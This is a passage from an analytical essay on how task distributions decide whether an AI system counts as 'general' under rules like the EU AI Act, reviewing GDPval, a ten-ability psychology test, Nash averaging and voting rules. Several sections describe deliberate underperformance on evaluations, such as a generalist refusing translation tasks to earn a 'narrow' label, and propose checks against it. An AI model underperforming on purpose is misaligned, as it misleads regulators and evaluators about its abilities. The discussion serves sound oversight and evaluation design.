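The protein predictor counts as narrow, which is probably right. It produces atom positions, so it fails the criterion, and its abilities are all in one domain. GPT-6.2 almost certainly counts as general-purpose, since it generates text and can do many kinds of work. A system that designs proteins by writing out their amino acid sequences is harder to classify, because a sequence is a string of letters. The Commission counts computer code as text but doesn't mention protein sequences. If they also count as text, the company would have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

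Computing power also measures what goes into a model, and its relation to the model's abilities can change. If better training methods let developers build a broad model with a tenth of the computing power, more broad models will fall below a fixed threshold. The European Commission calls computing power "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves room to change its approach.

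The Act has a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes further duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update this threshold, and that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months.

There is still a decent case for using computing power, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. A published list of tasks would also give developers something to train for, or to fail deliberately if they wanted to avoid the duties. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that, when the guidelines were drafted, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably. In the final version,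 the Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

### Weighting tasks by economic value

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues rejected, among others. It gives a reason for choosing tasks, which is that people pay for them, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has 90 cleaners who earn £20,000 each and 10 surgeons who earn £300,000 each. The surgeons are 10% of the workers but receive 62.5% of the wages. A machine that outperformed humans only at surgery would do most of the economically valuable work if measured by wages, but a tenth of it if measured by number of workers. A specialist system could therefore qualify as AGI if wages are the measure.

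OpenAI later had to make such choices explicit when it built a benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selected the tasks.

1. They took the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, which gave nine.
2. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the tasks in each occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks did, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency in a US government database.
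3. In each sector, they chose the five digital occupations with the highest total wages.
4. They recruited professionals, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work.

This produced 44 occupations, one fewer than the rule implies. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published five for each occupation, or 220 in total. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the main score is how often they prefer the model's.

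Under this rule, an occupation with 59% digital tasks gets no weight, while one with 60% can get as much as one that is entirely digital. Physical work is missing, as are tasks that need proprietary software, personal information, a lot of unwritten know-how or communication with other people. The data on output and wages are American, so an occupation that matters mainly in another country may not appear. Unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, can't be selected because it has no wages.

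Wages help determine which occupations the benchmark includes, but a plain average over its 220 published tasks gives each of the 44 occupations the same weight, about 2.3%. The weights therefore aren't proportional to GDP, despite the benchmark's name. One occupation counts as much as another even if its workers earn ten times as much in total or its sector is twice as large.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated each task's value by multiplying the time it takes a professional by the median hourly wage. In the published set, the values run from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a mean of about $398. Weighting tasks by value instead of equally would raise the most valuable task's share of the total weight from about 0.5% to 4.7%. It would probably also lower the models' scores, because the models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and longer tasks tend to be worth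 more. At least two distributions over the same 220 tasks therefore fit the description "economically valuable", and they would give different results.

Whether a model succeeds also depends on the pass mark. In the 2025 tests, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. (Much stronger models have since replaced it.) But a model can lose to an experienced professional and still be competent. When other experts re-examined work on which GPT-5 had lost, they judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, and acceptable or even better than the professional's in the rest. Much of this work would pass under the EU's definition, which requires a model to perform tasks "competently", whereas OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people.

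The protein predictor would score close to zero on GDPval, even if its predictions were worth billions to drug companies, because it can't read a request or produce a spreadsheet. A system specialised in one of the 44 occupations could get at most about 2.3% from that occupation, though a system that could do all of an accountant's work could probably also do some tasks from related jobs.

### Weighting tasks by human psychology

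The third approach starts from theories about the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The paper divides cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

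| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

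Both models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. (The total for GPT-5 is also a point below the one that Fourati reports in comparing different kinds of average.)

A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%. As with any requirement to pass every task, that label depends on which abilities are on the list, not on their weights. The weights do affect lower scores, including those people quote as measures of progress. If each ability's weight were capped at 20%, GPT-5 could score anywhere from 30% to 84%, depending on the weights chosen.

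Factor analysis also offers little support for equal weights. It can help show that memory and mathematics are separate abilities, since people who are good at one aren't always good at the other. But it relies on differences between people, and an ability can be essential even if people hardly differ in it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

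The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Calculus is worth 2% and speech recognition 4%. The writing tests include English spelling and punctuation, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn 9 points for a 90% score on speed while being unable to store any new memories. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar concern about a system that scores 90% in total but forgets everything between conversations, and they recommend publishing the separate scores as well as the total.

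An established theory makes it harder to pick tasks to suit a product. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, makes this point about the ten abilities, since a system can't pass by doing well on a few convenient ones. But the paper also separates the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results. AI researchers made those decisions, and psychology did not require the choices they made.

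The list of abilities also involved choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces it to a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. That aim is reasonable, but if touch and movement had stayed on the list, a chat assistant, which has no body, could not reach 100%, however good its reasoning.

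Another score based on the same theory goes to the opposite extreme. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) rates a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, then calculates

generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score).

Two composite indices built on the same theory of human abilities weight physical ability differently. One gives it half the weight, so a system with full marks for reasoning and language but no ability to sense or move would score 0.5. The other, from Hendrycks and colleagues, gives it no weight, so the system would lose no marks for lacking touch or movement.

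Specialist systems do badly on the ten-ability test, partly by design. A system that only transcribes speech could score 4%, and a perfect system that only does mathematics could score 10%. The protein predictor would score zero because the test includes nothing like its work. A specialist in a single ability can't score more than 10%, so it would count as narrow under any higher pass mark.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep their score separate from economic value. They argue that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent, and they criticise a reported plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to treat AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. The protein predictor, for example, could conceivably pass a profit test while scoring zero on all ten abilities.

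### Tasks that are hard to score

Some tasks are missing from these tests or count for little because they are difficult to score, so neither economics nor psychology explains all of the choices.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program can check whether code runs or an equation balances, but judging a business strategy takes people, time and some agreement about what a good strategy is. If a model scores 0.9 on the verifiable half of a job and 0.5 on the open-ended half, its average is 0.7, but its score would be 0.9 on a benchmark with only verifiable tasks. The larger the gap between the two scores, the more such a benchmark exaggerates how general the model is.

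GDPval goes further than most benchmarks in testing work without a single right answer, and the time needed to grade it shows why others avoid such work. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of the 220 published tasks, testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or at least 2,000 hours if experts do each one separately.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 published tasks, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python programs. Those 12 include three of the five tasks for software developers. Skipping them all cuts the weight of software development from about 2.3% to 1%, although its economic value hasn't changed. The grader also agreed less with experts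 when it judged the more capable OpenAI models. This matters because the grader is based on GPT-5, and other researchers have found that models often favour their own answers.

Even with human graders, GDPval leaves out part of what makes office work open-ended. Each request comes with the necessary files and fairly exact instructions, and the model has one attempt. In real jobs, people often have to find out what their manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to look in the files. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a score can depend on how much of the task someone has done before handing it over.

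Hendrycks and colleagues accept less precision to make their test broader. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so people can use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers themselves. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

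### Rules that spare narrow systems

Rules that restrict general systems but not narrow ones must define "narrow". The definition can depend on what a system can do or on what its provider says it is for. The EU's AI Act uses both approaches, in different parts.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on what it can do. If a company advertised a chat assistant's underlying model only as a tool for biologists, the model would still count as general-purpose because it could do many other things. The exemption covers models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as the ones in the table that transcribe speech or forecast the weather.

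For high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, the provider's stated purpose matters much more. According to Mayer Brown's summary of draft guidance from May 2026, a system's instructions, sales materials and technical documents help determine its purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A provider can therefore influence which tasks count by changing the manual. This makes some sense when the law is about a particular use, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a system is general, since changing the manual doesn't change what the system can do.

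A capability test also has a gap, because the definition applies to a model and not to everything a company sells under one name. Suppose a company combines twenty narrow models, for transcription, translation, protein structures and so on, and a simple program sends each request to the right one. The product can do a wide range of tasks, but on a literal reading it might not contain any general-purpose model. An assessor who scored the whole product would call it general, just as G became stronger when its resource budget included P.

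An exemption for narrow systems also assumes that they are less dangerous, which need not be true. The Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. A model that only designed viruses could take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, and still fall outside those duties because its abilities were too narrow. Other rules might cover it.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat this kind of danger separately from generality. They define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as one that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that either could arrive before AGI. Such a system might score very low on their ten abilities and do badly on GDPval, whose tasks come from ordinary paid work. An assessor deciding whether to exempt a specialist system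 therefore needs to test directly for the harm it could do, even when the system is correctly labeled narrow.

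## Who should set the task distribution and how to limit that power

When a system counts as general under some reasonable task distributions and narrow under others, whoever chooses the distribution decides whether the system is called general. Every possible chooser either lacks some of the information needed or has a stake in the result, so limiting the chooser's discretion matters about as much as deciding who chooses.

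### What each candidate knows and wants

The table assumes a law that puts extra duties on general systems and exempts narrow ones.

| Who chooses | What they know | What they gain from the label | How bias would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal test results, planned uses | "Narrow" avoids duties, "general" helps sales | Tasks the system fails get most of the weight |
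| Regulator | The law's purpose, reported incidents | "General" widens its powers, "narrow" saves work and pleases industry | Limits move after one company complains |
| Independent evaluator | How to test, how other systems score | Repeat business from whoever pays | Verdicts suit the client, or the list favours tests it already sells |
| Users | What they ask the system to do | "Narrow" keeps the system cheap and unrestricted | Common jobs crowd out rare, dangerous ones |
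| People exposed to harm | What failures cost them | "General" brings duties that others pay for | Alarming but unlikely tasks get heavy weights |

Developers know the most, but some have handled benchmarks badly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two cases. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI, but neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results. According to *GardenBench* (2026), outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the developers did.

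It is less clear how widespread the problem is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities between nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for and ten others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect.

These developers wanted their models to look capable. Under a law that exempts narrow systems, a developer might want its system to look less capable, and it is much easier to make a system fail a test than pass one. An easy check is to compare the task list a company proposes to the regulator with its advertisements. If the advertisements promise help with forty kinds of work and the list has five, someone should ask why the other thirty-five are missing.

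The FrontierMath case also shows that an evaluator's independence depends on who pays. Even an honest evaluator has a lot of discretion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares three ways of weighting the tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The tasks are grouped into families. If one family has 100 tasks and another has one, counting all tasks equally gives the first family 100 times the weight of the second, while counting all families equally gives them the same weight. METR's compromise, based on square roots, gives the first family ten times the weight. All three methods are defensible, and because METR's choice is public, others can recalculate the results.

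Users can set weights well in a field they know. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment banking work, at least four experienced bankers had to agree on the criteria and weights for each task. GPT-5.4 stayed first under every alternative weighting the developers tried. Bankers know what banks need from a system, but they may know much less about what a bank's customers lose when the system makes a mistake.

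Those customers rarely get a say. Branford and Kraft argue that most people affected by benchmarks can't contest them, and cite an analysis that found several of 20 question-answering data sets over-represented men and Western places. They also warn that inviting excluded groups to contribute achieves little if someone else still decides what counts as success.

It seems best to divide the work. How much a task matters under a law is a political question, so the regulator, which courts and voters can hold to account, should set the limits on the weights. Users and other people affected by the system should nominate tasks and help decide how to score them. An evaluator should run the tests with money that doesn't come directly from the developer. The developer should supply information and have a right to object in public, but should not choose the weights.

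### Fixing the weights before testing

Fixing the weights in advance works only if the people who set them don't already know the scores, and a developer usually knows them from internal tests.

One remedy is to fix the task weights before a system exists. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, gives its three levels of tasks 30%, 30% and 40% of the weight. Within each level, it gives more weight to tasks that overlap less with others. Its developers measured the overlap after a first round of testing, then froze the weights for all later systems. Developers of those systems can't influence the weights, but the first systems tested did, and the weights will become outdated if people start using driving models differently.

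Published weights also give developers a target. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to top a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task puts the model first on it. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median model would need 13 if the leaderboard ranked models by average score and 22 if it ranked them by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the figures are 16 and 44.5.

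A developer who wants the label "narrow" has an easier job. If the generalist G from the earlier example refused to translate, its score with equal weights would fall from 0.63 to 0.45, below the pass mark. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but doesn't prevent this kind of refusal, because a system can recognise a translation request it hasn't seen before.

### Requiring a verdict to hold across the admissible set

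If a verdict has to hold under every admissible weighting, the parties gain nothing by arguing for one admissible weighting over another. They will argue instead about which weightings to admit, and whether a side wants to admit more or fewer depends on who bears the burden of proof.

If no task can have more than 40% of the weight, G scores between 0.42 and 0.84, depending on the weighting. A law that imposes duties only on systems that are general under every admissible weighting would exempt G. A law that exempts only systems that are narrow under every admissible weighting would impose duties on G, even though G's scores and the set of admissible weightings are the same. Under the first law, a developer wants a large set, because one weighting under which its system is not general is enough for an exemption. Under the second, a developer wants a small set.

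The second rule seems better for a law about the risks of broad systems, because the developer has the most information and can do the most to resolve doubts. But the rule needs sensible limits. With no cap, even the protein specialist P scores 0.95 under one weighting and would lose its exemption.

An assessor can turn the first rule into a score by using the admissible weighting that gives the system its lowest result. That score depends heavily on the system's weakest tasks, so one odd result can change it a lot. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the harmonic mean. In a benchmark of 498 programming tasks, one near-zero result carried 33.6% of the weight in a score for Claude Opus 4.5. Capping each task's weight limits this effect, and the assessor can repeat the tests on the weakest tasks.

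Buyers don't all need the same verdict on a system. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that let each user request a comparison under any weights from a permitted set. Such a benchmark would suit a laboratory choosing a system, but a law has to treat every copy of the same system alike.

### Letting a game set the weights

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes *Nash averaging*, a method that calculates the task weights so that no person chooses them. It uses a game in which one player picks a system, or a mixture of systems, to get the highest score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to make that score as low as possible. The task distribution is the second player's mixture at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method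 uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

The main advantage is that duplicating a task makes no difference. If someone splits protein structure into ten identical tasks, the ten share the original task's weight, so the trick that earlier made P look general no longer works.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on published results for 20 players, most of them programs and one a human baseline, across 54 Atari games. Programs had appeared to be better than humans, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first place. They concluded that the collection favoured games that programs of the time were good at. The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all players in the equilibrium mix get the same score.

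A more serious problem is that a developer could influence the weights by entering extra systems. When only P and G are entered, the second player puts all the weight on chess, G's worst task, where G scores 0.30 and P scores 0. If a developer adds a chess program that scores 1 on chess and 0 on everything else, the weights become about 43% for protein structure, 41% for chess and 16% for planning. All three systems then score about 0.41, so P ties with G although neither has changed.

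The way scores are scaled matters too. For Atari, Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that the worst was 0 and the best was 1. If we do this with only P and G, protein structure gets half the weight and the two systems tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which systems and tasks people supply, and that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge systems on just a few tasks and can't give important tasks more weight. In the example with the chess program, translation and coding get no weight. The equilibrium can also change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, where systems play each other, a tiny change in the results moves it from an even split between two systems to one system alone.

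*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to language models, using a game in which one player picks a prompt and two others pick models. The paper also simulated developers who keep releasing models to climb a ranking. When the ranking used average performance, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the prompts, whereas they stayed more varied when it used the game. How tasks are weighted can therefore affect how general future systems are, as well as how general they look.

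An assessor who only wants to deal with duplicates doesn't need a game. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) proposes weighting items by how close they are to each other, so that near-copies can't inflate the weights. To use this for tasks, somebody would have to decide how to measure the distance between, say, chess and planning.

Nash averaging is useful for checking whether a list contains redundant tasks, but it is a poor basis for a legal label because a company's duties could change when a competitor submits a new system for evaluation.

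### Letting the tasks vote

Another option is to treat tasks as voters. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose combining results with voting rules instead of averages. Each task ranks the systems, so nobody has to compare the size of a gain in chess with one in translation. (Nash averaging is itself related to voting. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes it as a rediscovery and generalisation of a voting rule called maximal lotteries.)

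G beats P on four of the five tasks, but this doesn't determine whether either is general. An assessor could treat the pass mark as an imaginary system that scores 0.5 on every task. G beats it on three tasks and P beats it on one, so by majority vote G would count as general and P as narrow. The result would still depend on the task list. If ten protein tasks replaced the single one, P would beat G by ten votes to four.

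Voting also has limits that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it gives an overall ranking whatever the tasks' rankings are;
- if every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking;
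- no single task always decides the result;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Rankings by win rate break the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tasks rank three models A, B, C, three tasks rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Across the nine tasks, A and B each beat another model ten times, so they tie. If we add a model D that loses to B on all nine tasks and to A on six, B leads A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives A 17, which doesn't affect the order.) B's developer could break the tie this way by entering a weakened copy of B. So although the mean win rate is harder to rig by training on the tasks, developers can rig it by adding models.

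A simple majority vote between each pair of models avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. In the same example, before D enters, A beats B by six tasks to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt also measured how stable those are. They defined *diversity* as how much the ranking of models differs between tasks, from 0 to 1. To measure *sensitivity*, they calculated how far the overall ranking could change if random labels replaced some of the correct ones in each task. Replacing labels this way keeps the order of the models within a task but shrinks the gaps between their scores.

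| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the ranking |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the ranking |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the ranking |

Across the seven benchmarks that use averages, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by swapped pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move. Across eleven benchmarks that use win rates, which were tested by adding weaker models instead of random labels, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50, respectively.

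In a benchmark that uses averages, shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a task affects the ranking in the same way as reducing the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt's experiment therefore also tests reweighting, although they call these changes irrelevant. In the main version, one task could count at least 100 times as much as another, which few people would accept. But even when the weights could differ by a factor of at most two, 13% of pairs of models on OpenLLM swapped order, and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

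This makes it hard to produce a stable ranking of general systems, because a test of generality needs diverse tasks. Many models on a leaderboard have nearly the same score, so small changes reorder them. Pass/fail classification is less affected, because a system well above or below the pass mark keeps its label.

A task list's diversity also depends on which systems are tested. Sha and Zhao found that scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. An assessor therefore can't measure a list's diversity once and assume the figure holds for new systems.

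Later work is somewhat more hopeful about voting. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out that real rankings have structure, so a voting rule doesn't have to handle every logically possible combination. Their study uses measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, rather than tasks. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The figure fell to 80.84% when the voters were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Rankings from tasks as different as proteins, letters and chess might conflict even more. If voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it.

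### Whether any benchmark can show generality

All these methods assume that a good enough list of tasks can support a claim of generality. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) deny this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. He finds arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

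Raji and colleagues make a similar complaint about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them partly by practical concerns such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Researchers and companies nevertheless treated high scores as progress towards general abilities. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks can't fix this, because every data set is finite and reflects somebody's point of view. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities with audits, error analysis and tests designed to expose failures.

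Branford and Kraft cite a later review of 445 language-model benchmarks that supports part of this criticism. More than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

Some newer benchmarks choose tasks more systematically, which answers the charge that the tasks are arbitrary. GDPval started from wage data, and the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues started from a psychological theory, but both lists are still finite.

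Sha and Zhao reply that critics have mostly described what can go wrong without measuring it in particular benchmarks. Their measure estimates an upper limit on how many independent abilities a benchmark distinguishes. A test of how models use software functions has 20 categories but a limit of 1.5, while a programming benchmark with a single label has a limit of 29, which further checks reduced to eight or nine. The measure can show that a benchmark tests fewer abilities than its categories suggest, but it can't detect abilities the benchmark leaves out.

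A third reply is that a finite test can support a claim about a defined set of tasks. An assessor who draws 200 tasks at random from a register of 10,000 can estimate how well a system does on the whole register. Nobody can draw a random sample from "everything", so Raji and colleagues are right about unqualified claims of generality, but their argument does not rule out a claim that names its tasks and weights.

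### Regulating by hazard instead of breadth

A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by asking how dangerous a system is. Suppose a biology model is as good at designing viruses as P is at predicting protein structures, and can do nothing else. Like P, it is narrow under every weighting with a 30% cap, so a law that exempts narrow systems would exempt it. An average across tasks is the wrong measure here, because one ability is enough to cause the harm, and low scores on other tasks, such as chess, don't make the model any safer.

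In a hazard test, the evaluator checks directly whether the system gives someone substantial help with, for example, making a pathogen. The test needs no task weights, but someone still has to decide which hazards to include and how much help is too much. The results may also be hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in how they report chemical and biological tests. It recommends that developers give any details they can't publish to an independent third party.

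The best argument for keeping breadth in the law is that hazard tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Suppose each use of a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm that nobody foresaw. A system with ten uses has about a 1% chance of at least one such harm, while a system with 1,000 uses has a 63% chance. Abilities can also combine. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. A chat assistant that can both program and write persuasive letters could help run a fraud that would be difficult with either ability alone.

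The arithmetic exaggerates the difference if most of the extra uses are harmless or closely related, but the basic point is sound. Experts can probably list most of the dangerous uses of a virus-design model, and nobody can do that for a chat assistant. This is a good reason to supervise broad systems more closely, but not to exempt narrow ones from hazard tests.

A sensible law would therefore use both hazard tests and breadth. Hazard tests would apply to any system in a risky domain, and a system's breadth would determine how widely the evaluator has to look for unlisted dangers. Weather models and similar systems could need no further evaluation after a quick screening.

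### A protocol for the assessor

1. **Screen for hazards.** Ask what the system produces and who could misuse it, and run full hazard tests if the answers are worrying. The screening is cheap. The full tests need scarce specialists and sometimes secure facilities.
2. **Set the burden of proof.** State the law's purpose and whether "narrow" or "general" has to hold under every admissible weighting. This costs little money but probably a long political argument.
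3. **Collect the tasks.** Take nominations from all five groups and merge near-duplicates. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package, can measure the list's diversity and sensitivity, but it needs scores from a range of systems. Expect weeks of meetings, and pay people who would otherwise be unable to attend.
4. **Fix the rules.** Publish the weight limits, pass mark, scoring rules and resource budget before testing, and keep the questions private. The evaluator will have to write new questions as old ones leak, and outsiders will have less chance to spot bad ones.
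5. **Test independently.** Compare the results with the developer's advertisements and customers' experience, in case the system failed on purpose. This is usually the most expensive step. Expert grading can take 2,000 hours or more, as with GDPval. Cutting the standard error of G's chess score to 0.01 would take about 2,100 games, although games between programs are cheap.
6. **Calculate the verdict.** Find the lowest and highest scores in the admissible set, apply the burden of proof from step 2, and publish the score for each task. The calculation takes seconds, but a close result means paying for more tests.
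7. **Reassess after changes.** Repeat the tests when the system gets a major update or new tools, or when people start using it for something that isn't on the list. Each repeat costs nearly as much as the first assessment, so the regulator should decide in advance which changes are large enough to require one.
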